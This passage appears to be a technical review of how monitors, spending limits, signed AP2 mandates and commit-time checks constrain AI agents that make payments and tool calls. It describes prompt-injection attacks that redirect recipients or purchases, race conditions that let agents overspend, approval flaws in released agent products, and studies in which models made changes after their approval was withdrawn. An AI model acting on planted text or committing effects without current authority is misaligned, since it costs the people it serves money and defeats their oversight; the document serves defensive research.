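| Wrong value | Cases | Provenance only | Value must appear in the request | IntentFlow |
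|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email recipient | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Web address of a service | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| File path | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Meeting participant | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Authorised value, but for a different intent | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless tasks completed, of 50 | | 50 | 34 | 50 |

The provenance check let every case through because every source was trusted. The word-for-word check stopped every case but also blocked 16 harmless tasks in which the user had referred to a person or service by another name. IntentFlow could translate those names, so it completed all 50 harmless tasks.

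The researchers supplied the contracts in IntentFlow's tests, so its zeros mainly show that the comparison works when the contract is right. In two cases, the supplied contract wrongly listed the attacker's web address. A simpler check that relied only on the contract let both attacks through, while IntentFlow caught them with a separate list of approved addresses. In practice, a model has to write the contract, and the models that Zhu and Wang tested on intent certificates often missed the limits in a request. When Ameur and colleagues had a model write the contracts for 400 other tasks, no decision changed, but they caution that those tasks are not a hard test of contract writing.

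#### Tasks that IntentFlow wrongly blocked

IntentFlow was stricter in other tests. It wrongly blocked 4 of 50 harmless tasks designed to be difficult. In a replay of tasks adapted from AgentDojo, it blocked 5 of 20 because the user had named a database or service and IntentFlow's list had a different address for that name. In a test of web addresses, it blocked 16 of 30.

These errors show that the repair has moved the difficulty to IntentFlow's hand-written lists of names and addresses, which can become outdated just as a supplier file can. When IntentFlow asked the user about unresolved addresses instead of blocking them, it completed 28 of the 30 tasks, up from 14. The researchers assumed that the user always answers correctly, which is optimistic.

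The labels on arguments are another weakness. IntentFlow applies its strict rule only to arguments that someone has marked as determining whom or what a call reaches. The paper declares these roles in advance for its four tools. When software inferred the roles of 150 arguments from other tools, it missed 25.9% of those that needed the strict rule. None of the four tools made payments. A company using this method for pay_vendor would have to put the amount under the strict rule too, or a price of 4,800 dollars from a trusted file might pass.

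The main benchmark had 200 attacks, most of which used untrusted text. Checking provenance alone let 101 succeed, and IntentFlow let 24 succeed. All 24 changed the content of an email, calendar entry or file but not its destination. An authorised recipient can therefore still receive harmful text, such as a false invoice.

For payments, if the manager entered the supplier in a form, the monitor could compare supplier numbers directly, which would again avoid most of this guesswork. The provenance label would then confirm that the number is genuine, and the grant would determine whether the agent may pay that supplier.

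### Labels that the agent assigns

An agent can also label its own work. For example, it might tag each proposed payment as "routine renewal", "new purchase" or "unclear", with a rule that routine renewals go ahead. Before relying on these tags, a company would probably compare a sample of them with the tags its finance staff would choose. If the two agreed 95% of the time, the arrangement would seem safe.

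People can agree on what an action is even when nobody has permitted it. For example, "software renewal" is a fair label for the annual plan, but the payment is 4,300 dollars over the limit.

Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, measured the label and the action separately. Their system uses language models to help combine records from two brain-imaging collections, both covering people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. The tables have short, undocumented column names. One column, Dx, holds diagnosis codes, but no record shows whether 0 or 1 stands for schizophrenia. A model can correctly label the column as a diagnosis and still lack the evidence to merge it with the other collection.

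In each of 230 decisions, the model proposed a label and chose one of four actions: accept the mapping, try to recover from a problem, abstain, or refer the case to a person. Each case came with a proposal from an earlier stage, which the model was supposed to check. The researchers ran every case once with this proposal hidden and once with it visible.

| Share of the 230 cases | Gemma4-12B, hidden | Gemma4-12B, visible | Qwen3-4B, hidden | Qwen3-4B, visible |
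|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matched the reference | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.600 | 0.726 |
| Action matched the reference | 0.409 | 0.830 | 0.265 | 0.374 |
| Both matched | 0.387 | 0.765 | 0.230 | 0.296 |
| Model tried to commit without enough evidence | 0.378 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.352 |

With Gemma, label agreement barely changed when the proposal became visible, while agreement on the right action rose from 41% to 83%. Someone who tracked only the labels would have seen almost no difference.

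Qwen's results are more worrying for anyone who relies on label scores, because its labels improved while the share of cases in which it tried to commit without enough evidence rose from 20% to 35%. It also committed more often overall, in 62% of cases, up from 41%.

#### How far the result extends

Part of Gemma's improvement follows from the design, because a model cannot respond correctly to a proposal it cannot see. The two models are small, and each ran once in each arrangement. The researchers derived the reference answers from their own rules, without a panel of experts, so agreement means consistency with those rules and not necessarily correctness. The task was data curation, so the study does not show how often a procurement agent would label a payment correctly and then make it without permission.

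The need for separate measurements does carry over. A company testing its procurement agent should record both how often the agent's tag was right and how often it proposed only payments that a grant covered.

#### Missing answers and repeated answers

A label score can also hide missing answers. The audit added a required field in which the model had to state whether the earlier proposal matched its own label. All 230 outputs from each model were in the correct data format, but Gemma left out the field in 23 and Qwen in 77. The system sent these cases to a person instead of reading the missing answer as "no". A monitor for payments should do the same when an agent omits a tag.

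The researchers also wrote a program that repeated its first answer. It scored perfectly on a set of artificial cases, then got every case wrong once they changed the decisive evidence. They did not run the language models on the changed cases, so this result is evidence about the test, not the models. But a procurement agent that tags every payment to a vendor as a routine renewal would appear just as accurate while the vendor sold only monthly renewals. A company can detect this by giving the agent pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as contract length, and checking whether the tag changes.

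#### A separate check before committing

This system's remedy is a fixed program, called a gate, that decides whether the evidence supports the model's proposal. If decisive evidence is missing or contradictory, the gate sends the case to a person, however plausible the label is.

The gate also blocked useful work. With Gemma, it refused the diagnosis column for one collection, leaving all 157 records without a usable diagnosis. The refused mapping matched the diagnosis already in use for every record, so the refusal prevented no errors. It was still reasonable, because the evidence available to the gate did not establish what the codes meant. The equivalent for a payment is to check the permission grant regardless of which tag the agent has chosen.

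### What labels remain useful for

Labels are most useful when the company controls whoever writes them. If its own engineers run the server that reads contracts, the company can reasonably let calls labelled read-only run without approval. Model Context Protocol suggests graduated trust like this, though it reports that few clients yet distinguish between servers.

A monitor can also use a label, like an agent's explanation, to make a check stricter without trusting the label much. It might ask the manager about any tool marked destructive, or refuse an account number marked untrusted. If such a label is wrong, the company loses some time but no money. Provenance labels are valuable for this purpose. Even without a contract, they stopped about half of the attacks in IntentFlow's main benchmark. However, the monitor must not treat a missing warning as permission.

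Labels can also help the people who review tools and approve calls. Someone writing registry records could start with the tools marked destructive, then compare each finished record with the server's hints. A mismatch would suggest that either the record or the hints are wrong, as when a tool marked read-only turns out to write to a history file. An approval request could display the hints next to the exact payment. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project knew of no client that did this.

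The same post suggests testing a new annotation by asking whether it would still be useful if some servers got it wrong. An annotation that is useful only if it is true is a contract, and the authorisation system or the running software has to enforce it. A tag that marks a tool as able to spend money would pass, because it could prompt a closer look even if some makers forgot to add it. A tag stating that a tool never charges more than 500 dollars would fail, and the company should set that limit on the payment credential instead.

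## Spending limits and signed payment mandates

The grant for the software renewal allows one payment, so the monitor only has to record whether the agent has made it. Suppose the company also lets the agent buy office supplies as staff need them. Nobody has listed these payments in advance, so the company has to limit their total as well as the size of each one.

### What a spending permission has to fix

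A grant for office supplies might contain these limits:

| What the grant fixes | Entry | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Either of two named suppliers | The agent pays a shop named in a planted email |
| Amount per payment | At most 300 dollars | One mistaken order uses up the month's money |
| Total | At most 500 dollars | Five payments of 300 dollars cost 1,500 |
| Number of payments | At most five | Fifty payments of 10 dollars leave the accounts team with fifty receipts to check |
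| Period | One calendar month | Nobody can tell when the agent may start on another 500 dollars |
| Currency | US dollars | A payment of 300 British pounds passes as 300 |

The monitor can check the payee, the amount and the currency from the call itself. It needs a record of the agent's earlier payments to check the total and the number of payments. A limit on single payments does not limit cumulative spending. For example, a hundred payments of 45 dollars would each pass a 300-dollar limit but cost 4,500 dollars together.

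The same division appears in payments on blockchains, which are shared ledgers without a central bank. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these payments and divides each into four stages: discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. At authorisation, a simple token approval can specify a spender and a maximum amount. Rate limits and cumulative limits depend on earlier transactions, so they need a wallet or contract that keeps a history. Some systems exchange payments off the blockchain and settle them later in a single transaction, so a counter on the blockchain would be out of date until settlement.

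The period of a spending limit also needs an exact definition. If the limit is 500 dollars per calendar month, the agent could spend 500 dollars on 31 October and another 500 on 1 November. A limit over any 30 days prevents this, but the monitor must keep the date of every payment, and staff may find it harder to work out how much is left.

### Two payments at once

Even a monitor that keeps a running total can let the agent overspend. Suppose the agent has spent nothing this month and places two 300-dollar orders at the same moment, for toner from one supplier and chairs from another.

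| Step | What happens | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor checks the toner. 0 + 300 is within 500, so it allows the payment. | $0 |
| 2 | The monitor checks the chairs. 0 + 300 is within 500, so it allows the payment. | $0 |
| 3 | The company pays for the toner, and the monitor records it. | $300 |
| 4 | The company pays for the chairs, and the monitor records it. | $600 |

Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which step happens first. The monitor checked both payments correctly against the total it had, but it checked the second before counting the first. The overspend grows with the number of payments in progress, so ten such payments could cost 3,000 dollars unless the grant also limited their number. That limit needs its own counter, which can fail in the same way.

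The monitor can prevent the race by setting the money aside when it checks the payment. It allows a payment only if

spent + reserved + amount ≤ limit

and it adds the amount to the reserved sum in the same step, which no other call may interrupt. For the toner, the sum is 0 + 0 + 300, so the monitor allows the payment and reserves 300 dollars. For the chairs, it is 0 + 300 + 300, which is over the limit, so the monitor refuses. Agenra protects its count of uses in a similar way, by counting each use before the tool runs.

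All copies of the monitor must share one counter. If the company runs two copies for speed and each has its own total, the agent can spend 500 dollars through each.

### When the outcome is unknown

A reservation is temporary, and what happens to it depends on the payment. After the monitor reserves 300 dollars for the toner, there are four main possibilities:

| Outcome | Spent | Reserved | Still available |
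|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier charges 300 dollars | $300 | $0 | $200 |
| The supplier charges only 280 dollars | $280 | $0 | $220 |
| The bank declines the payment | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| The connection fails and no answer arrives | $0 | $300 | $200 |

In the last case, the monitor should keep the reservation and check with the payment service whether the toner payment went through. It should not release the money after an hour, because the agent could then buy the chairs, and the company would have paid 600 dollars if the toner payment had gone through.

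To look up a payment, the monitor must be able to identify it. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe giving each payment a stable identifier at the discovery stage, so that retries and later records refer to the same debt.

Keeping the reservation can delay legitimate purchases. An order for 250 dollars would have to wait, even though the company may have spent nothing. Someone on the accounts team should therefore resolve any reservation whose outcome the payment service cannot confirm. The company also needs a rule for when the monitor reserves money in one month and the bank settles the payment in the next. The simplest is to count the payment in the month of the reservation.

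### Single-use permissions in AGATE

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against limits of this kind. The company can issue a grant that sets the permitted tools, the target, an expiry time, a maximum per call, a cumulative maximum and a number of uses. A person can also approve a particular request while the agent is working. This approval covers only that session and the request's exact arguments, so the agent needs a new approval if it changes the recipient.

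AGATE handles a payment in three steps.

1. It looks for a grant or approval that covers the call, has not expired and has a use left. If the grant limits amounts, the gate must be able to read the amount from the call. A call with an unreadable amount is not covered.
2. It checks whether the data in the call may go to that destination, and whether the call repeats an earlier one.
3. If it still allows the call, it deducts one use and the amount from the grant before the tool runs.

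As in Agenra, the use stays counted even if the tool then fails. If the harness reports whether the tool finished, AGATE records that separately. Because the first and third steps are separate, a gate that handles several payments at once must also keep a second payment from passing the first step before the earlier payment completes the third, or the race could return.

#### The ledger of repeated effects

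AGATE also keeps an "effect ledger", which groups calls by what they act on. Suppose the agent pays a supplier 300 dollars and then proposes to pay the same supplier 290. The arguments differ, so comparing the exact requests would not link the two payments. If the payee is recorded as the target, the ledger gives both the same key, and the gate sends the second payment to a person for approval even if the grant has uses left.

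Checking payments against a ledger can catch an accidental second payment or a large purchase split into small ones, but it would also interrupt two legitimate orders from the same supplier. The ledger only covers one session and has limited space.

The effect ledger records that the gate reviewed a call, including repeats that the gate sent to a person and that may never have run, so it does not show whether money has moved. To learn what the agent spent, the company has to compare AGATE's records with those of its bank or payment service.

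AGATE's main results concern its data checks and records more than its spending limits. The gate refused at least one call in six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks because its data checks flagged legitimate reuse of content. The data checks also missed a case in which the agent rewrote a parameter. Rebuilding the history from the records, however, gave the same result as the live system in all 63 scenarios on each of two platforms.

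### Signed mandates in AP2

A company can enforce its own limits inside its systems, but when its agent buys from another business, the seller and the payment company also need evidence that someone permitted the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, provides this evidence in mandates, which are signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy or pay. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, is continuing work on the protocol.

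AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, prepares the order and makes the purchase. Here it is the procurement agent.
- The merchant supplies the order and signs it.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for an approved purchase.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the merchant.
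- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user the terms and obtains her consent.

One business may have several roles, and a card network may also take part. AP2 expects the shopping agent to use a language model but forbids the trusted surface from using one. All checks must run in deterministic code, whichever role performs them.

There are two kinds of mandate, each with an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits for an order that does not exist yet, while a closed mandate covers one finished order.

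| Mandate | Open form | Closed form | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Acceptable merchants, items and quantities | One order that the merchant has signed | The merchant |
| Payment | Acceptable payees, amounts, dates and payment methods | One payment for that order | The credential provider, and the card network if there is one |

If the user is present, she sees the finished order and approves the closed mandates herself. If she is away, the agent signs them within the limits of the open mandates she approved earlier.

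#### The renewal as an AP2 purchase

Suppose the manager wants the agent to renew the software while she is on holiday. The purchase has seven steps.

1. The agent drafts open mandates for 40 seats from the present vendor, with one payment of at most 500 dollars.
2. The trusted surface shows her the draft. She confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
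3. The vendor prepares an order for 40 seats at 480 dollars and signs it.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the vendor's signed order, so neither will work for a different order.
5. The credential provider compares the open and closed payment mandates. If the payment is within the limits, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
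6. The vendor compares the order with the checkout mandates and requests payment. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The vendor and the processor return signed receipts.

The agent drafts its own permission, so the manager has to read the draft before she approves it. AP2 also allows a version of step 2 in which the signing key belongs to the company that provides the agent. The vendor and the credential provider then have to trust that company to have obtained her consent.

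#### Who enforces which limit

If the agent proposed the 4,800-dollar annual plan, the credential provider would refuse, because the payment mandate allows at most 500 dollars. The credential provider would not catch an order for 38 seats at 480 dollars, because the payment mandate does not include the number of seats. The vendor has to check the number of seats, although it profits from the sale. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. If a dishonest vendor skipped its check, the company could use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but it would already have paid.

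When the vendor enforces the limit on items, every item in the order must match an entry in the mandate, and the quantities must be equal. An order for 41 seats would fail, as would one that added a support plan.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a check must also fail if the mandate contains a kind of limit that the checker does not recognise. The merchant or credential provider can then ask the user to approve the finished order directly. This is a sensible way to fail closed, but it cannot enforce a limit that someone forgot to include in the mandate.

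#### The office-supplies budget as a mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a separate constraint for most of the entries in the office-supplies grant. In simplified form, October's mandate could be:

```
allowed_payees:    supplier A, supplier B
amount_range:      max 30000, currency USD
budget:            max 500.00, currency USD
agent_recurrence:  ON_DEMAND, max_occurrences 5
execution_date:    1 October to 31 October
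```

The budget constraint limits the total spent under the mandate and has no period of its own. Setting the recurrence constraint to monthly requires payments to be a month apart. A budget of 500 dollars a month for several purchases therefore needs a new mandate each month.

AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, so 300 dollars is 30000, but its own example has a maximum of 100.50. Its budget example is 1000.00, and it doesn't state whether the unit is dollars or cents. If a company and its credential provider read these fields differently, they could disagree about a limit by a factor of 100.

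AP2's budget rule requires the checker to confirm that the new amount plus the amounts already approved does not exceed the maximum, and to add the new amount to the total after approving it. The rule does not require the check and the update to happen in one step, so a credential provider could follow it and still approve both the toner and the chairs.

AP2 also tries to prevent overlapping purchases by forbidding an agent that has presented an open mandate from presenting another until it receives a signed rejection of the first. But the agent has to follow this rule itself, because credential providers, networks and processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates. AP2 suggests that ordinary code should check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key, which would help if the model cannot access the key. A company should still ask whether its credential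 provider reserves money before approving a payment.

It should also ask whether the provider enforces budgets at all. According to its documentation, FARIGATE, a product that verifies AP2 mandates, records limits on budget and recurrence but does not yet enforce them, because they depend on earlier payments.

#### What changed from version 0.1

The first version of AP2 had three mandates. AP2 describes them as follows:

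- The intent mandate set the conditions under which an agent could buy something, particularly while the user was away.
- The cart mandate recorded the user's approval of particular items at a particular price.
- The payment mandate told the card network and the card's issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

In version 0.2, the open checkout mandate serves many of the same purposes as the old intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate resembles the old cart mandate. The payment mandate changed more. It now authorises a particular payment and can contain limits that the credential provider enforces. Some writing about version 0.2 still uses the old names.

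### Limiting losses instead of preventing manipulation

AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and does not try to stop people from manipulating agents. It treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. If planted text leads an agent to make a poor purchase, the limits in the mandates are supposed to keep the worst possible loss within known bounds.

Suppose the vendor in the renewal example also sells a premium edition at 12.50 dollars a seat, and the mandate accepts either edition. A misled agent could buy 40 premium seats for 500 dollars, which is 20 dollars more than 40 standard seats would cost, but it could not use the same mandate to buy the annual plan. If the mandate had no maximum, the possible loss would depend on what the vendor sells and on any limit on the card.

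Limiting losses is a reasonable aim, and it fits the view that an agent's reasons cannot authorise spending. But this protection is only as good as the limits in the mandate, and a purchase can stay within them without being what the user wanted. Two security analyses from 2026 examine these weaknesses.

### What a valid signature proves

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied version 0.2 of the protocol, from the preparation of keys to the storage of receipts. They listed 48 threats across five ways of deploying it and rated eight as high in at least one. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a test system and demonstrated all eight threats on it, along with countermeasures. The ratings therefore describe what could go wrong in systems like theirs and don't measure how often real purchases go wrong.

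In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. The signatures protect a mandate from changes after signing, but product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents influence the mandate before then, and AP2 does not sign them. If one of these misleads the agent, the result can be a validly signed mandate for a poor purchase.

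Aviv and colleagues make the same distinction for limits. They require credential providers and merchants to enforce the limits in an open mandate, without assuming that those limits match the user's wishes. They also require that each closed mandate work only once, and that an open mandate allow several payments only while all cumulative limits still hold.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested the sample agents that come with AP2. They found that text supplied by a merchant could influence an agent's actions and choices without invalidating any signature.

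#### Limits that nobody filled in

AP2 supplies two sample shopping agents for developers to build on. The agent for purchases with the user present creates mandates with no limits, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The agent for purchases without the user present fills in a list of payees and a range of amounts.

Leaving out the limits is less careless when the user approves the finished order, because she can see the price. But she may not notice that the payee is wrong or that a cheaper product would have been good enough, and without limits the software has nothing to check the order against.

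Louck and colleagues measured how much the two limits would have helped by applying them to faulty purchases from tests with 27 versions of various models.

| Fault in the purchase | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The payment went to another payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| The price was above the listed price | 534 | A maximum equal to the listed price rejected all of them |
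| The order had an extra item but the same total | 597 | The maximum accepted all of them |
| The agent chose a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

These are good results for two simple checks, although they depend on how tight the maximum is. The test did not include AP2's limit on items, which should reject an order with an extra item because the quantities would no longer match.

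#### A-VIP: tying the purchase to what the agent was shown

Louck and colleagues also propose a defence, A-VIP, which treats the user's signed request as the limit of the agent's authority. It has three main parts.

The first protects payment details. An agent looks up the user's payment methods before there is an order, so no mandate can limit that step. Under A-VIP, the agent supplies only the identifier of the current session, and the credential provider identifies the user from her login, so the agent cannot choose whose account to look up. The provider returns a token that works once, for one order and one merchant.

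The second part compares the order with a record of the products and prices that the merchant displayed. A-VIP accepts the order only if:

- every item and price matches the record
- no quantity is larger than the user requested
- the currency is one that the merchant displayed
- the total equals the sum of the items
- the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product

Taxes and delivery charges can pass if they appear as separate items that the merchant displayed or the user authorised. The renewal's total of 518.40 dollars would match the record if the vendor had listed the 38.40 in sales tax, but it would still exceed the company's limit of 500.

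The third part covers purchases where the order matches the listing but the agent chose a more expensive product than the request needed. If the user has not set a budget, A-VIP prompts her to confirm the extra cost over the cheapest product that meets her stated requirements.

#### How well A-VIP worked

The comparison with the listing rejected all seven kinds of altered order in the tests and raised no false alarms. It relies on matching and arithmetic, so rewording a product description does not affect it. A-VIP also scans for suspicious text, but the scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a stress test, and Louck and colleagues treat it as a secondary measure.

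In 68 cases, the agent had chosen a more expensive product at its listed price. The comparison correctly accepted all 68 because the orders were consistent. The third part asked for confirmation every time, largely because of how the rule works, since each product cost more than the cheapest suitable one.

Louck and colleagues also tested A-VIP on 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It interrupted with an unnecessary question on all 16 requests without a budget and on none of the 8 with one. The researchers conclude that stating a budget removes these interruptions without weakening the protection.

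That conclusion seems too favourable, because a budget well above the price of the cheaper product also stops A-VIP from asking about a poor choice. If the manager allowed 500 dollars for either edition of the software, the agent could buy the premium seats without A-VIP asking. The company would lose at most 20 dollars, which may be acceptable, but a question could have avoided that loss.

A-VIP also misses a poor choice that costs no more than the alternative, and an unwanted accessory that the merchant sells as part of a single product. When it does prompt the user, the protection depends on her reading the prompt before she confirms.

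## Approvals that expire or cover a different action

A manager can read every question her agent asks, approve the annual plan for $4,800, and still find that the company has made a payment she did not permit. Her approval may have lapsed before the payment, because she withdrew it or the vendor changed the terms. Or it may never have covered this payment, for example because her screen showed the price but left out an argument that commits the company for three years.

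Programmers call the lapse a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same danger in reusing the result of an earlier check. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied the term to language-model agents, which often read something in one tool call and rely on it in a later one. An approval can also fail to match the action even if nothing has changed since it was given. A monitor that only rechecks whether the manager's approval still stands will miss this mismatch, because the approval is still valid but covers a different action.

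### Seventeen flaws in released products

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, the notices in which software makers describe flaws they have fixed. They concern the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product did, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. The table gives three examples of each kind.

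| Failure | What someone had approved | What the product then ran |
|---|---|---|
| Approval outlived a change | A script | The same script after someone had rewritten it |
| Approval outlived a change | A command | A different program, after a change to the list of folders where the computer looks for programs |
| Approval outlived a change | An action waiting in a queue | That action, after the policy had become stricter |
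| Approval never covered the action | A command displayed on screen | The command with arguments that the display had left out |
| Approval never covered the action | A file transfer | The transfer on a different machine |
| Approval never covered the action | A plug-in at one fixed version | Other code, from a branch whose name matched that version's identifier |

The 17 advisories establish that both failures have occurred in released products, but the counts do not measure how common either failure is. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection rules excluded other flaws, such as forged approvals. A check that looked only for withdrawn approvals would have missed most of the 17.

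Each fix closes the reported flaw by checking one fact, such as whether a script still matches the approved copy, but leaves the product open to changes in other facts. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) describes a related flaw in released agent software that rebuilds an action from stored data after someone has approved it. The rebuilt action can have the same format, tool and approval number as the original but affect a different resource. For example, a payment call could keep the manager's approval number while the supplier number changed from 2071 to 3118.

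### One complete set of evidence

Santos-Grueiro's general rule, commit-time authorisation, is that when an effect commits, at least one complete, current set of evidence must authorise exactly that effect. An effect commits at the last point where the system could still withhold it. The paper calls such a set a "justification", but "evidence bundle" is less misleading because the set contains no reasons in the ordinary sense. A bundle can hold five kinds of evidence. The examples concern the annual plan.

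| Evidence | What it has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with the power to permit this effect has done so, and the permission still stands | The manager's approval of the 4,800-dollar payment |
| Premise | The facts on which the permission depends have not changed | The vendor's offer is still the version she read |
| Dependency | Any steps that must come first are complete | The accounts team has opened the budget |
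| Binding | The request about to run is the one that the grant covers | The payee, amount, seats and contract length all match |
| Eligibility | This route to the effect is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task the agent is working on |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three are optional, because some effects depend on no outside facts or earlier steps. In symbols, the rule is:

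CTA(x, C) ⇔ there is a bundle J in C such that Valid(x, J)

Here *x* is the current state of the systems together with the exact effect, and *C* is the collection of bundles offered in support of it. Valid(*x*, *J*) means that *J* contains every kind of evidence the policy requires, and that each piece comes from a trusted source, is true now and belongs to *J*.

A single bundle of evidence therefore has to pass every test. A check that combined valid evidence from different bundles could approve an effect that nobody currently permits.

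#### Combining two approvals

Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this with a system that tracks requests as numbered tickets. In the example, four things happen before an agent changes the status of ticket 42.

1. Someone gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7.
2. An edit moves the ticket to version 8.
3. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8.
4. Someone revokes approval 4. Approval 3 remains live.

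| Evidence offered | Is the grant live? | Does the premise name version 8? | Result under commit-time authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, version 7 | Refuse |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| The grant from approval 3 with the premise from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | Refuse, because the pieces come from different bundles |

The weaker check would accept the last row. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, but the only person whose approval still stands agreed to version 7. To prevent this combination, each piece must carry its bundle's identifier.

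The same thing could happen with the annual plan. Suppose the manager approves the vendor's first offer, the vendor adds a three-year commitment, and a director approves the new offer and then withdraws her approval. A monitor that combined the manager's approval, which is still in force, with the director's record of the new terms would commit the company for three years. We don't know how often real systems make this mistake, because none of the 17 advisories describes it and it appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

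#### When another approval remains

The rule also avoids some needless refusals. If the director had not changed her mind and the manager had withdrawn her approval instead, the director's bundle would still be complete and the payment could proceed.

To apply this, the company has to record where each permission came from. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must not run if the agent's permission came only through that manager, but it may run if someone else had granted the permission independently. The company cannot distinguish these cases if it records only that the agent may export data. Likewise, a helper's task may still be waiting in a queue when someone cancels the job it belongs to, so Tran-Truong and colleagues have DelegateGuard check the whole chain of grants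 when the helper acts.

### Checking and acting in one step

CommitGate, the system Santos-Grueiro built to apply the rule, sits in front of the component that makes an effect permanent. A trusted program collects signed evidence into bundles, taking each fact from the source responsible for it, such as the approval service or the ticket service. The agent can pass along a bundle's identifier but cannot write or alter the bundle's contents. CommitGate refuses the action unless it finds a single complete, valid bundle.

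The result of the first approval check is only provisional, because someone could revoke the approval a moment later. The component that makes the change therefore checks again in the same indivisible operation as the change, so that nothing can happen between the two. A database can do this with a lock or a conditional write.

That is harder when different services hold the approval and the resource, as with most payments. The company's approval system cannot stay locked while a bank processes a charge. In CommitGate, the approval service checks the bundle and issues a temporary permit for the exact effect. The permit works only once and only before it expires, and the service holding the resource uses it up as it makes the change.

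A permit can keep working after its approval is revoked. In one simulated case, the approval service issued a permit at clock tick 10 that expired at tick 12. The approval was revoked at tick 11, but the permit still worked until tick 12. A shorter lifetime narrows this gap but makes more legitimate actions fail. In a desktop test with sixteen workers sharing one client program, almost no actions finished within a tenth of a second. When each worker had its own program, on cloud machines, about 96% did. A company that needs a revocation to take effect immediately has to make permits revocable or coordinate the two services more closely.

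### What agents do when permission changes

The second check would matter less if agents reliably noticed that an approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models and 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a local service. The prompt told the models to make the change only while the approval and the conditions attached to it still held. Partway through, the simulated owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent then received no signal, received a factual notice, or could check the status with a tool. The table shows how often each model completed the task by making an unauthorised change when nothing enforced the rule.

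| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused the rest, so its figures come from a selected group of tasks.

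The high rates in the "no signal" column are partly unavoidable, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered that the approval had been withdrawn. In the other 14, its ordinary reading tools could have revealed the change. Four of the models still each completed the action without authority in 8 to 13 of those 14 runs, and Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

A notice nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. Qwen failed 15 times with a notice, 12 of them because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12. These results support notifying agents promptly, but a notice can't help if the owner withdraws the approval after the agent last checks.

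The protected services allowed no unauthorised effects, which follows from the design, because the services and the scoring applied the same rule. The agents' responses to refusals are more informative. Each agent had 42 protected runs in which it could still finish in a permitted way, for example by renewing an outdated premise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of these runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

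Ordinary task scores would not reveal these failures. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked the permission just before the agent was due to change the customer's account. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet still made the change every time. The official scorer gave all twelve runs full credit because it checks only the final state of the database.

#### Approvals in LangChain

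LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. It shows the state at the time of the model's request, then executes the call once it is approved, without checking whether anything has changed since. The model gets no turn in between, so it cannot reconsider the call.

Santos-Grueiro ran 25 trials designed to change the approval or the ticket during this pause, and 23 of them reached it. LangChain applied all 28 changes the models had requested, although none had valid authority. With CommitGate's check attached through one of LangChain's extension points, the system refused all 28.

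In one failure that involved no outside interference, the models had approval for two changes to a ticket at version 7 and sent both in one message. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which ended the approval for the second, but LangChain still applied the second change.

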